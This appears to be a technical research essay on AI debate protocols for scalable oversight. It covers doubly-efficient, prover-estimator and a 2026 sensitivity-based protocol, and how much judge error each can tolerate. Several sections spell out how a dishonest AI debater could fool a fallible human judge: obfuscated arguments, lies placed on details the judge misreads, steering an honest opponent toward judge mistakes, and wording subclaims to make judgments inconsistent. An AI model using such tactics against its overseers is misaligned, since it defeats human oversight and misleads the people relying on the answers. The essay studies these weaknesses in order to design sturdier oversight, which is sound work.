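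None of this changes how much judge error the protocol can tolerate. Holland and colleagues also assume the oracle's probabilities are correct, and a shift of 1/(16d) moves the plan's result by at most 1/2400, far below the margin of 0.1. The drift check compares Alice with the raters, so it cannot detect that the raters are wrong. It could even do harm, because if the raters have a small, steady bias, an Alice who keeps reporting the correct probability would appear to be drifting.

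Their introduction does raise the problem that the framing of true evidence can affect how people interpret it. In the theorems, the judge's answer depends only on the question and the entries attached to it. If Alice can also influence the answer through her choice of words or the order of her points, β has to be the judge's bias under the most misleading framing she can find. That may be much larger than the bias researchers would measure with neutral wording.

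### One answer that is always wrong

A judge who is slightly off on many questions can meet the 0.1/K condition. But a judge who is always wrong about one unfamiliar statistical method, and right about everything else, has a largest bias of 1 and fails the condition unless K is below 0.1. A plan with such a low K would be of little interest, since reversing every human answer would change its result by less than ten percentage points. For any plan that depends substantially on human judgment, the bound therefore guarantees nothing if the judge is always wrong about even one topic.

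The debate may still reach the right answer. If 66 of the 99 studies count in favour of caffeine, a majority remains after 16 wrongful rejections, although the bound no longer holds after the first. Measured by largest bias, a judge who is always wrong about one study scores the same as one who is always wrong about all of them.

Some plans even tolerate errors on average. The first plan in the table picks one study at random. The debaters draw the study jointly, so Bob cannot steer the debate towards one that the judge misreads. If the judge always misreads nine of the 99 studies, the plan's result changes by at most 9/99, or about 0.09, which is still within the margin. Only the judge's average error over the studies matters, because the plan chooses its study at random. A plan that reads all 99 studies lacks this protection, because Bob chooses where to object.

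Brown-Cohen and colleagues present Theorem 6.2 as a partial answer to the fallibility of human judgment, because the plan only has to beat random guessing by a constant margin. They leave open the question of an oracle that answers some questions wrongly, and propose two more precise versions of it. In the first, the number of errors is limited, but they may fall anywhere. In the second, the affected questions are chosen at random, and the oracle's answers to them may be wrong in any way.

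In the review with 66 favourable studies, an adversary who can place the judge's errors needs 17 to overturn the majority. If the errors fall at random, it takes close to 50, because many fall on unfavourable studies and offset the errors on favourable ones. Real judges are probably somewhere in between. Their errors cluster in subjects they don't understand, which is worse than chance, but nobody has placed them where they would do the most damage. A dishonest debater who chooses the argument can bring the errors closer to the worst case by finding one that relies on those subjects.

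The 2024 version of the paper adds that future models might separate two kinds of uncertainty. If 75% of raters see a flaw in a study, careful experts may disagree about it, or most of the raters may not understand the method and be guessing. Theorem 6.2 uses the same number in both cases. UK AISI has since proposed a model in which the judge may be wrong on a fixed share of questions. *How to Avoid Debate* gives proofs with a single AI system for robust plans.

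## What does prover-estimator debate average over?

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument before Bob can object to a step. In prover-estimator debate, as in the 2018 game, the debaters expand only one branch at a time, so the full argument can be much longer than the part they write down. In earlier versions of this method, a dishonest debater could build an argument with a flaw that nobody could find.

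### Flaws that neither debater can find

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the weakness with the question of whether a large number is prime. Suppose it is the product of two large primes, so it is not prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows this without finding the factors. Alice claims the number is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

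Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where the factor lies. If he could pick out the false claim at every level, he could factor the number, and no publicly known method does that in a reasonable time for numbers this large. (In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported undisclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes the official advice to point to elliptic curves, a different family of codes from those based on factoring.)

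Bob could pick a range at random, but Alice would divide it into ten again. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit test number, this would take about 300 rounds, and Bob's chance of ending at the factor would be about 1 in 10^300.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. In their version, the honest debater also has an argument, which is a proof that the primality test is reliable. The dishonest debater can answer it as Bob answered Alice, by saying that some step must be wrong but she doesn't know which. A judge who checks a few steps will find no mistakes in the honest proof, and almost certainly none in the dishonest argument.

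They doubted that this example would cause trouble, because a judge might see that checking the proof is far easier than factoring. But people debating physics questions in their experiments produced obfuscated arguments that were much harder to tell from honest ones. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe for such arguments, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough rounds, she either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost any conclusion.

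### How the debate runs

Prover-estimator debate no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who breaks claims into subclaims. Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each one is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
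2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on how the earlier ones turn out.
4. Random draws with Bob's probabilities mark each subclaim true or false, and a fixed program works out what the marks imply for the claim above. The stake is the gap between that result and Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice wins it if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
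5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat on it until the debate reaches a leaf question.
6. The judge answers the leaf question. Alice again wins or loses the gap between this answer and Bob's probability, depending on the direction she named.

The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob. Steps 2 to 5 only check Bob's probabilities against one another, so the judge gives only one answer, at the end.

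The rewards grow by a factor ρ at each level. Suppose the caffeine review depends on twelve studies, the verdict on each study depends on twelve points about its method, and each point depends on twelve details that a judge can check. That makes three levels and 1,728 leaf questions. If ρ is 4, the rewards are:

| Claim under debate | What Bob's probability is compared with | Most that Alice can win |
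|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | Alice's answer | 1/256 |
| The review | Bob's probabilities for the studies | 1/64 |
| One study | Bob's probabilities for the points | 1/16 |
| One point | Bob's probabilities for the details | 1/4 |
| One detail | The judge's answer | 1 |

The final stake is 256 times the opening reward. The stakes grow to stop Bob from hiding a large error at the top behind many small ones further down.

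### Stability and the 2026 correction

How far Bob can spread out an error depends on the argument. Suppose eight of the twelve studies are sound and favourable, and the answer to the review is yes if more than half are. To make the answer look doubtful, Bob sorts the eight good studies into four pairs and gives each pair a 5% chance of being bad, with never more than one bad pair at a time. He is then off by only five points on each good study. But any bad pair leaves six good studies out of twelve, which is not a majority, so his probabilities imply an 80% chance of yes, and he is off by 20 points on the review.

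Bob can't do better than this factor of four. The majority fails only if at least two of the eight good studies are marked bad, so the chance of failure is at most half the expected number of bad marks. If each study's probability is off by at most e, the expected number is at most 8e, and the chance of failure is at most 4e.

This ratio is called the stability, ρ. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's overall probability for every subclaim is within e of the truth, the probability he implies for the claim above is within ρe of the truth. A two-thirds majority has ρ = 4, and requiring all twelve studies to be good would give ρ = 12. In complexity theory, the same quantity is called fractional block sensitivity.

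The 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. The old definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning Bob's probability for each study given the results for the earlier ones. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which are his overall probabilities for each study. In the example, Bob's marginals are all within five points of the truth. But once the first study in a pair comes out bad, he says the second is certainly bad too, and that conditional probability is off by 100 points. The old definition covered only a Bob whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right, so it didn't apply to the Bob in this example.

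The old theorem also required errors to shrink by at least half from each level to the one above. Beth Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), pointed out that this excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be right. The corrected version lets errors grow by the same factor ρ per level as the rewards.

### Why honesty pays

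Suppose the review's answer is yes and Alice says so, but Bob gives yes only a 30% chance. He gains 70% of the opening reward, about 0.0027. Alice says his figure is too low and lists the studies. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the studies, they imply a clear yes, and he loses 0.7 × 1/64, or about 0.011.

To avoid this loss, Bob must keep the implied probability at 30%. Because ρ is 4, he must be off by at least 17.5 points on at least one study. Alice picks the study where he is furthest off. If he covers up that error too, he must be off by at least 4.4 points somewhere on the next level, and by at least 1.1 points on some detail. The judge gives the true answer on that detail, and Bob loses about 0.011, four times what he gained. If the stakes had stayed the same at every level, he would have come out well ahead, because his error shrank from 70 points to about one.

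The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 generalizes this. It has two conditions, that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her decomposition and that the decomposition is ρ-stable. If each condition holds on at least a share 1 − γ of questions, then some honest strategy earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions. With three levels (d = 3) and ρ = 4, the guaranteed expected payoff is 1/256.

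Honest arguments that are not stable have no such protection. If a proof has a thousand steps and all of them must be right, Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right and the whole proof a low chance, and Alice may be unable to show that any one estimate is far off. Because Bob can defeat long honest arguments as well as obfuscated ones, Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples in *Debate update*, where the difficulty was to tell the two apart.

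### Why lying does not

In the prime number example, Bob doesn't know where the factor is, so he gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know either. After three levels, she has picked one of 1,000 ranges, and Bob gives it a 0.1% chance. If she says this estimate is too high, she wins 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. Her average gain is zero, and she does no better by saying the estimate is too low.

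The soundness proof extends this to every strategy Alice might use. It shows that some Bob can produce probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Suppose she is given a subclaim, Bob's probability for it, and an answer that is either correct or drawn at random according to that probability. If no simple test built from Alice's own abilities gives noticeably different average results in the two cases, she can't systematically profit from Bob's errors.

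Bob can still be badly wrong on individual claims. If half the claims of a certain kind are true and Alice can't tell which, he can give each one a 50% chance of being true. He is then off by 50 percentage points on each, but Alice guesses the direction of his error correctly only half the time. Her wins and losses cancel only over many questions, so the theorem can't guarantee that she will lose on a particular one.

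The proof builds Bob's probabilities step by step, starting with all combinations of answers equally likely. Whenever one of Alice's tests can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the procedure shifts them in the direction the test indicates. This kind of correction is called online gradient descent, and a standard result shows that it must stop after a limited number of steps. Nobody can run the procedure, because each step requires the correct answers. It only shows that a suitable Bob exists and limits how much computation he needs.

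The soundness half of Theorem 6.1 says that for any strategy of Alice's and any η > 0, some Bob keeps her average payoff over questions below

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

So apart from the small term η, she can earn only the opening reward, in proportion to how often she is right. This half doesn't need stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety. Without it, the protocol may fail to reward some true answers, but it still doesn't reward false ones.

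The limit on Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The paper treats the width q as a constant, but at a width of twelve the factor 2^(3q) is already about 69 billion. Bob must also be able to use whatever Alice knows. In reply to a comment on the blog post, Irving said the argument assumes the two have similar abilities, and that a much stronger Alice could steer towards flaws that Bob doesn't suspect.

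### The average is over questions

Since Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, the paper uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob sees it and responds as well as he can. Alice chooses the strategy that gives her the highest reward given Bob's response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her. Li and colleagues consider this kind of equilibrium harder to reach in training than one in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

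Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves. In equilibrium, Alice can't earn noticeably less than she would by being honest. She loses the opening reward on each question she gets wrong, so she can't be wrong often. If the conditions for completeness hold on all but a small share ε of questions, and both players are close enough to their best strategies, the corrected proof shows that she answers less than a 5ε share of questions wrong.

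This average is over top-level questions drawn from a stated distribution μ. If ε is 1%, Alice may be wrong on up to 5% of questions, so if only 2% are about medicine, she could be wrong on every medical question. The distribution also has to match the questions people will later ask.

The theorem still treats the judge's answers as correct by definition, so none of this averaging applies to them. The completeness proof depends on this assumption because Bob can keep his probabilities consistent at every level of the recursion, and Alice then relies on the judge at the end to show that they are wrong.

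### Adding the judge's errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not calculate what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong, but that calculation is easy to add to their proofs. The judge affects only the final reward, and a wrong answer changes that reward by at most 1. So if a debate between two given strategies ends at a misjudged leaf question with probability δ, Alice's expected payoff changes by at most δ.

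The proof of Theorem 6.2 uses two pairs of strategies, and the judge may have a different error rate in each:

- δ₁ is the leaf error rate when the trained Alice faces the Bob from the soundness proof.
- δ₂ is the leaf error rate when the honest Alice from the completeness proof faces the Bob who does best against her.

Let w be the share of questions that the trained Alice gets wrong. With a fallible judge, she can earn at most

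(1 − w)/ρ^(d+1) + η + δ₁

against the first Bob. An honest Alice would earn at least

(1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) − δ₂

against the second. In equilibrium, the trained Alice must do about as well as the honest one. Solving for w, with the paper's own allowances for η and for imperfect play, gives

w < 5ε + (δ₁ + δ₂) × ρ^(d+1).

The judge's errors therefore add at most (δ₁ + δ₂)ρ^(d+1) to the share of wrong answers. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρ^(d+1) is 256. If both error rates are 0.01%, the judge's errors add at most about 5 percentage points. If both are 0.1%, they add at most about 51 points, so the guarantee has little practical value. The theorem would no longer rule out Alice being wrong that often, though she may be wrong less often.

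This is tolerance for errors on average, which the doubly-efficient theorem does not provide in general. The judge may always be wrong about some leaf questions, as long as few debates end on them. But the permitted error rate falls quickly as arguments get deeper or less stable. The table shows how often the judge could be wrong in each pairing without the errors adding more than five points.

| Stability ρ | Depth d | Multiplier ρ^(d+1) | Permitted leaf error rate |
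|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 1 in 640 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 4 | 3 | 256 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 4,096 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 million | 1 in 84 million |

The last row is for a computation of about a million steps that Alice repeatedly splits in half. Both halves of a claim must be right, so ρ is 2 at each level, and 20 levels are enough to reach a single step. So for long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, tolerating errors on average is hardly different from requiring a judge who is always right.

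Random errors, unlike systematic ones, can be removed with little extra judging, because the judge answers only one leaf question per debate. If the judge misreads any question 1% of the time, independently at each reading, a majority of five readings is wrong only about once in 100,000 cases. In the example with a multiplier of 256, random errors then add at most half a percentage point to the share of wrong answers.

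A human could also work out what the subclaims imply for the claim above, instead of the program. Brown-Cohen and Irving's blog post describes the protocol this way, with the judge checking in every round whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier one. Errors in these checks matter less than errors at the leaf because the stakes are lower. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the same error rate at every check as at the leaf would raise the multiplier from 256 to 340.

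Judge error also makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking Alice's average payoff, which should reach a known level if she is honest and fall short of it if she can't find stable arguments she can defend. In the example, this level is 1/256, or about 0.004. A judge who is wrong on 1% of the leaf questions can shift the average up or down by as much as 0.01, which is enough to hide the difference.

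### How Bob can lead an honest Alice to the judge's mistakes

If Bob knows the judge's weaknesses, he can exploit them even against an honest Alice, although she chooses where the debate goes. In the completeness proof, she always picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth, so he can lead her wherever he likes by being most wrong there.

Suppose one detail in the caffeine review is true but the judge would call it false. Bob gives correct probabilities for everything except this detail and the study and point that lead to it, and he sets each of those three one percentage point too low. Alice follows his errors down to the detail and correctly says that his 99% is too low. The judge then says that the detail is false, so Alice loses 0.99, while Bob loses only about 0.003 for his small errors.

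An honest Alice otherwise earns about 0.004 per debate against a Bob who tells the truth. If Bob can do this on one question in 256, her average payoff falls to about zero, which is roughly what a liar earns against the Bob in the soundness proof. She can't protect herself by ignoring one-point errors, because Bob could make two-point errors instead. If she ignored much larger errors, he could lie about the top-level question without being caught.

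The error rate δ₂ can therefore be far higher than the judge's error rate on randomly sampled leaf questions. Suppose each of a review's 1,728 leaf questions has the same small chance of being one the judge always gets wrong, and Bob knows which ones those are. To keep δ₂ at 0.01%, at most one review in 10,000 can contain such a question, so the judge can be wrong on only about one leaf question in 17 million. In practice, Bob won't know every mistake, but training rewards him for each one he learns to exploit.

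The human debates that Barnes and Christiano studied suggest that such a judge would be hard to find. In each of two honest arguments they mapped out, less than half of the argument contained about 30 parts. At the leaf questions, the two sides disagreed by at most about four percentage points, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

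A dishonest Alice can exploit a judge's mistakes too, which raises δ₁. If she knows that the judge would accept a false detail, she can build her argument on it and collect the final stake when Bob gives that detail a low probability. Bob can remove her gain by predicting the judge's answer instead of the truth, but the debate then rewards matching the judge's mistakes.

If the judge's answers contradict one another, Bob may lose even if he can predict them. In a comment on the blog post, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who find positively worded claims probable and negatively worded ones improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them so that the judge's answers are inconsistent. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for giving probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem, and said that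 it can spoil the plan before the protocol plays any part.

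## Does a guarantee for every question ask more of the judge?

Prover-estimator debate allows a trained Alice to be wrong about every medical question, as long as medical questions are rare. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same stable arguments, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. The proof still assumes a judge who is always right.

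Alice first answers the question. Each level of the debate then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and writes down an answer to each. By a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, her answers must imply what she said about the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above a limit ρ, Alice loses.
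3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it.

After d levels, the debate reaches a leaf question, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer. Bob never has to say which of her answers are false, or how likely each one is.

### Measuring sensitivity

Suppose Alice lists twelve studies and says that eight are sound and favourable, and a majority decides the conclusion. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Any two of her eight favourable verdicts form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves six out of twelve, which is not a majority.

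Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that the sensitive blocks can carry if no single answer is overloaded:

maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

Alice's eight favourable verdicts form four separate pairs, so giving each pair a weight of 1 gives a total of 4. In prover-estimator debate, Bob used the same four pairs to hide a 20-point error behind five-point errors.

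A second calculation, the dual program, puts weights on the answers instead:

minimise Σ t_i over all answers i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and the answers in each sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

A weight of ½ on each of the eight favourable verdicts meets this condition, and the total is again 4. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing sensitive blocks and the second as hitting them. No packing can have a larger total than a hitting. Multiplying each w_B by the combined weight of the answers in B, which is at least 1, cannot lower the sum. When the new sum is grouped by answer, each t_i has a coefficient of at most 1, so Σ w_B ≤ Σ t_i. Since both totals are 4 here, neither can be improved. The largest packing total always equals the smallest hitting total, a result that *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*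 (2026) credits to a 2013 paper by Tal.

| What Alice claims | Errors that would overturn it | Weight on each answer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority holds, with 8 of 12 | Any 2 of the 8 | ½ | 4 |
| A majority holds, with 66 of 99 | Any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 | 3.9 |
| A majority holds, with 50 of 99 | Any 1 of the 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All 12 steps of a proof hold | Any 1 of the 12 | 1 | 12 |
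| The proof fails, at one named step | That step | 1 | 1 |
| A key premise holds, and so do 8 of 12 studies | The premise, or any 2 of the 8 | 1 on the premise, ½ on each study | 5 |

An AND of q subclaims, which requires all of them to hold, has sensitivity q. The sensitivity drops to 1 if Alice says the claim fails at a particular step, because only an error about that step could lead the judge to accept the claim.

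Bob picks each subclaim in proportion to its weight. In the last row, he picks the premise one time in five and each favourable study one time in ten. Li and colleagues describe the robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate* as a special case with equal weights. With a key premise, equal weights would mean giving all thirteen answers a weight of 1, so the total weight would be 13 instead of 5.

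Bob computes the sensitivity from the answers Alice has written down. Stability in prover-estimator debate is the same quantity computed at the true answers, which Bob may not know. With twelve subclaims, he has at most 4,095 blocks to consider. With many more subclaims, he would need a rule with a simple structure, such as a majority.

### How a random pick exposes a lie

Suppose only six of the twelve studies are sound and favourable, so the review's correct answer is no, but Alice says yes. With a limit of ρ = 4, she must call at least eight studies favourable, because a majority of seven would have a sensitivity of 7. If she calls eight favourable, at least two of those verdicts are false, and Bob picks a false one with probability at least ¼.

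Alice must then defend a false claim about one study. The verdict on that study depends on twelve points of method, and each point on twelve details, so she faces the same difficulty twice more. After three levels, the chance that she is defending a false detail is at least 1/4³, or 1/64, and if she is, the judge rejects it and she loses.

Theorem 4.2 of the paper generalizes this. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim, and let B be the set of her false answers to its subclaims. Correct answers would imply the correct conclusion, so correcting every answer in B would reverse her conclusion. B is therefore a sensitive block and has a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, because otherwise she would already have lost, so Bob's pick falls in B with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, Alice loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever her strategy.

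By Theorem 4.1, an honest Alice always wins if she can find decompositions with a sensitivity of at most ρ and can answer all the subclaims in them. If each claim splits into twelve subclaims and the argument is three levels deep, she answers 36 of its 1,884 subclaims in each debate.

The protocol rejects the obfuscated argument about prime numbers without anyone looking for a factor. Alice's claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor has a sensitivity of 10, so she loses if the limit is 4. Long honest proofs in which every step is necessary also lose because their sensitivity is too high, which is the main limitation of prover-estimator debate as well.

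A liar has only a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate, so the researcher has to repeat the debate to catch her reliably. The chance of catching her at least once in n debates is 1 − (63/64)^n, which reaches 99% at n = 293. The judge then answers 293 leaf questions instead of 1,728. With five levels, the judge answers about 4,700 instead of 249,000. Li and colleagues also prove that protocols that can only ask the judge questions cannot do much better than this.

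### Was averaging over questions necessary?

In the corrected version of their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and five colleagues say they believe an average-case analysis is necessary, and they leave formalizing this as an open question. Four of the six then wrote the October paper, which shows that stable arguments do not need an average over questions.

The new protocol still relies on an average, but the average is now over Bob's random picks. This is an improvement because a researcher who wants to know about caffeine can rerun the debate on that question with new picks. If a theorem guarantees only that Alice is right about most questions, it may not cover the caffeine question, and rerunning the debate doesn't change that.

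Training may also be easier, because Bob no longer has to adapt to each change in Alice's strategy. When Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in prover-estimator games in *When Debate Fails*, the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into equilibria that conveyed no information. Bob's rule in the new protocol is a fixed calculation, so it leaves no estimates for Alice to exploit. She could still exploit the judge, however, and their results do not show that the fixed rule would lead her to learn honesty.

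### Lies placed where the judge is wrong

Li and colleagues prove nothing about a judge who errs, so the calculations from here on are extensions of their proofs.

In the false caffeine review, Alice calls eight studies favourable, and for each claim she defends, she says that eight of the twelve subclaims hold. So Bob can reach 8³ = 512 details. If Alice lies as little as possible, two of her eight answers under each false claim are false. That makes 2³ = 8 false details, and Bob reaches one with probability 8/512, or 1/64.

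If the judge would accept all eight, Alice wins every debate, even if the judge is right about the other 1,720 details (99.5% of the total), and repetition doesn't help. Alice also has some choice over which details the eight are. Six studies are bad and she only has to misreport two, so she can choose the two whose flaws the judge is least likely to recognise. She has the same kind of choice at the levels below.

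Let b be the probability that a debate ends with the judge accepting a false leaf claim. A lying Alice then loses with probability at least ρ^(−d) − b. Once b reaches ρ^(−d), the theorem no longer guarantees that she has any chance of losing on that question.

The judge can also go wrong before the debate reaches a leaf. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that a decomposition is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the claim. The rule may reject valid decompositions that are hard to verify, which rules out some good arguments. Accepting an invalid one is more dangerous, and a leaf error rate does not include this kind of mistake. Suppose Alice lists two papers about the same trial as separate studies, and the judge doesn't notice. Every answer she gives may then be true although her conclusion is false, so checking a randomly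 chosen answer cannot expose the error.

### Repetition and the honest debater

With a perfect judge, an honest Alice wins whichever subclaims Bob picks. But if the judge is fallible and Bob ignores the weights, he can go straight to a detail that the judge misreads, as he could in doubly-efficient debate. To prevent this, a program can make the picks. It needs no knowledge of caffeine, because the weights depend only on Alice's written answers and the agreed rule.

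Suppose a program does this, and let a be the probability that an honest Alice loses a debate because it ends at a leaf question that the judge gets wrong. If a single loss in 293 debates counts as proof that she lied, she avoids being judged a liar with probability (1 − a)^293. This is about 75% when a is 0.1%, and about 5% when a is 1%. For this probability to be 95%, a could be no more than about 1 in 5,700.

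One harmless error by the judge can convict her. Suppose her claim that eight of the twelve studies are favourable is true, as is everything she says to support it, but the judge misreads one of the 512 details that the program can reach. The judge's answers still imply the right conclusion, because overturning even one point of method takes two misread details. But the debates reach the misread detail often enough that she wins all 293 only 56% of the time. Convicting her for a single loss removes the stability on which the protocol depends.

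Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse the same trade-off for a person who checks one AI system's claim through repeated questions. The first failed check leads to rejection. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be the smallest chance that the person performs a check correctly. Their bounds after n checks are:

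- a false claim passes with probability at most [1 − c(1 − q)]^n;
- a true claim passes with probability at least c^n, if the AI system always answers adequately.

The first bound sets a minimum number of checks and the second a maximum. In one example, the person starts with 98.5% reliability and tires slightly with each check. Any number of checks from two to eleven then keeps false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%.

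With the caffeine numbers, q is 63/64. If c is 99.9%, keeping false acceptance below 1% takes at least 293 checks, but a true claim is guaranteed a 90% chance of passing only with 105 or fewer, so no number of checks meets both targets.

Zhang and colleagues need c to hold for every response the AI system could give, including responses meant to mislead. If a person reliably overlooks one kind of flaw, their c is zero on responses with that flaw, even if their average reliability is 99.9%. So their model allows for human error but still sets a worst-case requirement over leaf questions.

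### Counting losses

A better rule is to convict Alice only when she loses more debates than an honest debater would. Engineers use this kind of rule for radio devices that prove their identity over a noisy channel, where a legitimate device's response sometimes appears wrong. *Expected loss analysis of thresholded authentication protocols in noisy conditions* (Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay, 2010) sets a threshold between the number of errors expected from a legitimate user and the number expected from an attacker. If rejecting a legitimate user is as bad as accepting an attacker, the threshold is halfway between the two numbers. The chance of a mistake is then at most exp(−nΔ²/2), where n is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the two error rates.

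By this formula, the caffeine debate needs almost 40,000 repetitions to bring both kinds of mistake below 1%. But the formula has to cover all possible error rates, and an exact calculation for rates close to zero gives much lower numbers. The table compares the two rules.

| Judge's errors | Honest Alice survives 293 debates if one loss convicts | Debates needed with a threshold | Losses that convict |
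|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.1% on every leaf | 75% | 610 | 4 |
| Random, 1% on every leaf | 5% | 1,700 | 28 |
| Systematic, 1 of 512 reachable details | 56% | 850 | 6 |

With the threshold, an honest Alice is convicted less than 1% of the time and a liar escapes less than 1% of the time. The last row assumes that the judge recognises all of the liar's false claims.

For random errors, taking the majority of five readings at each leaf works about as well as the threshold. At an error rate of 1%, 293 debates would need 1,465 readings, and an honest Alice would almost always survive all the debates. The threshold is more useful for systematic errors, which rereading cannot remove.

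The threshold works only if an honest Alice loses less often than a liar. Eight misread details scattered across different points of method would leave the conclusion of an honest review unchanged, but Alice would lose one debate in 64, as often as a liar facing a perfect judge. The liar, for her part, can halve her losses by placing four of her eight false details where the judge will accept them. The condition for telling the two apart is

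a + b < ρ^(−d).

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the two error rates must add up to less than about 1.6%. With five levels, the limit is about 0.1%. As the sum approaches the limit, the gap shrinks, and the number of debates needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

The same condition applies to training on single debates, because Alice gains nothing by lying about a question if a + b is below ρ^(−d) there. Now average over questions, and let δ₁ be the leaf error rate for the trained Alice and δ₂ the rate for an honest one. If training finds the best strategy for each question, the share of questions she answers wrong is at most

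(δ₁ + δ₂) × ρ^d.

The multiplier is 64 in the example, compared with 256 in prover-estimator debate, so the judge can be wrong four times as often in the example. A guarantee for every question therefore doesn't require a more accurate judge, provided that a program picks the subclaims and a single loss isn't treated as conclusive.

Real training may do worse, because the debaters also have to learn what the judge accepts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who meet a sequence of questions and see only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the right answer. For any constant m above 1, they construct a problem that the best deterministic learner can learn with m mistakes if all verdicts are correct. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to m × k for every learner.

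In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers except for k corrupted ones, the corruption adds only about k mistakes over a long run. In debate, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong several times as often, however long training lasts. Lechner and colleagues chose their problems to be hard, so this outcome is possible but not necessarily typical.

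### From leaf errors to wrong answers

Suppose Alice decomposes every question honestly, with a sensitivity of at most ρ at each claim. We can also use the proof of Theorem 4.2 to determine whether the judge's own answers to all the leaf questions, combined by the agreed rules, would give the right conclusion, by putting the judge in place of the lying Alice.

Suppose the judge answers every leaf question and the rules determine the results at each level above. If the top result is wrong, the subclaims with wrong results form a sensitive block at the true answers. Picking a subclaim using the weights for the true answers then selects one of these wrong subclaims with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at each level below, so the picks end at a misjudged leaf question with probability at least ρ^(−d).

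Each question that comes out wrong therefore contributes at least ρ^(−d) to the chance of drawing a misjudged leaf. Let δ be the leaf error rate when the top-level questions come from the distribution of interest and the leaf questions come from these picks. Then

share of questions that come out wrong ≤ ρ^d × δ.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a leaf error rate of 0.01% means that at most 0.64% of questions get a wrong answer. At 0.1% the limit is 6.4%, and at 1% it is 64%. As in prover-estimator debate, the result tolerates errors on average over leaf questions.

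The bound cannot be lower without further assumptions about the errors. Suppose the judge misreads two details in each of two points in each of two favourable studies. These eight errors overturn a review with eight favourable studies, and the picks land on one of them exactly one time in 64. Independent errors do far less damage. If the judge misreads each detail with probability 1%, and eight of the twelve subclaims hold wherever a claim is true, two errors rarely fall in the same point. About 0.3% of the true points then come out wrong, as do 0.02% of the favourable studies, and the whole review comes out wrong about one time in a million. The bound is 64% because it covers errors that cluster in the worst possible way.

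The leaf questions used to test the judge must be drawn the way the protocol picks them. In the argument with the key premise, a uniform draw from the thirteen subclaims would select the premise one time in 13, but the protocol's weights select it one time in five. A judge who is wrong only about such premises would therefore look much better under the uniform draw than the quality of the conclusions justifies.

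The leaf questions must also come from honest arguments. A judge could be right about every detail an honest Alice would bring up, so that δ is zero, and still accept the eight false details on which a dishonest Alice bases her review.

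## Can a protocol be built to survive a fixed share of judge errors?

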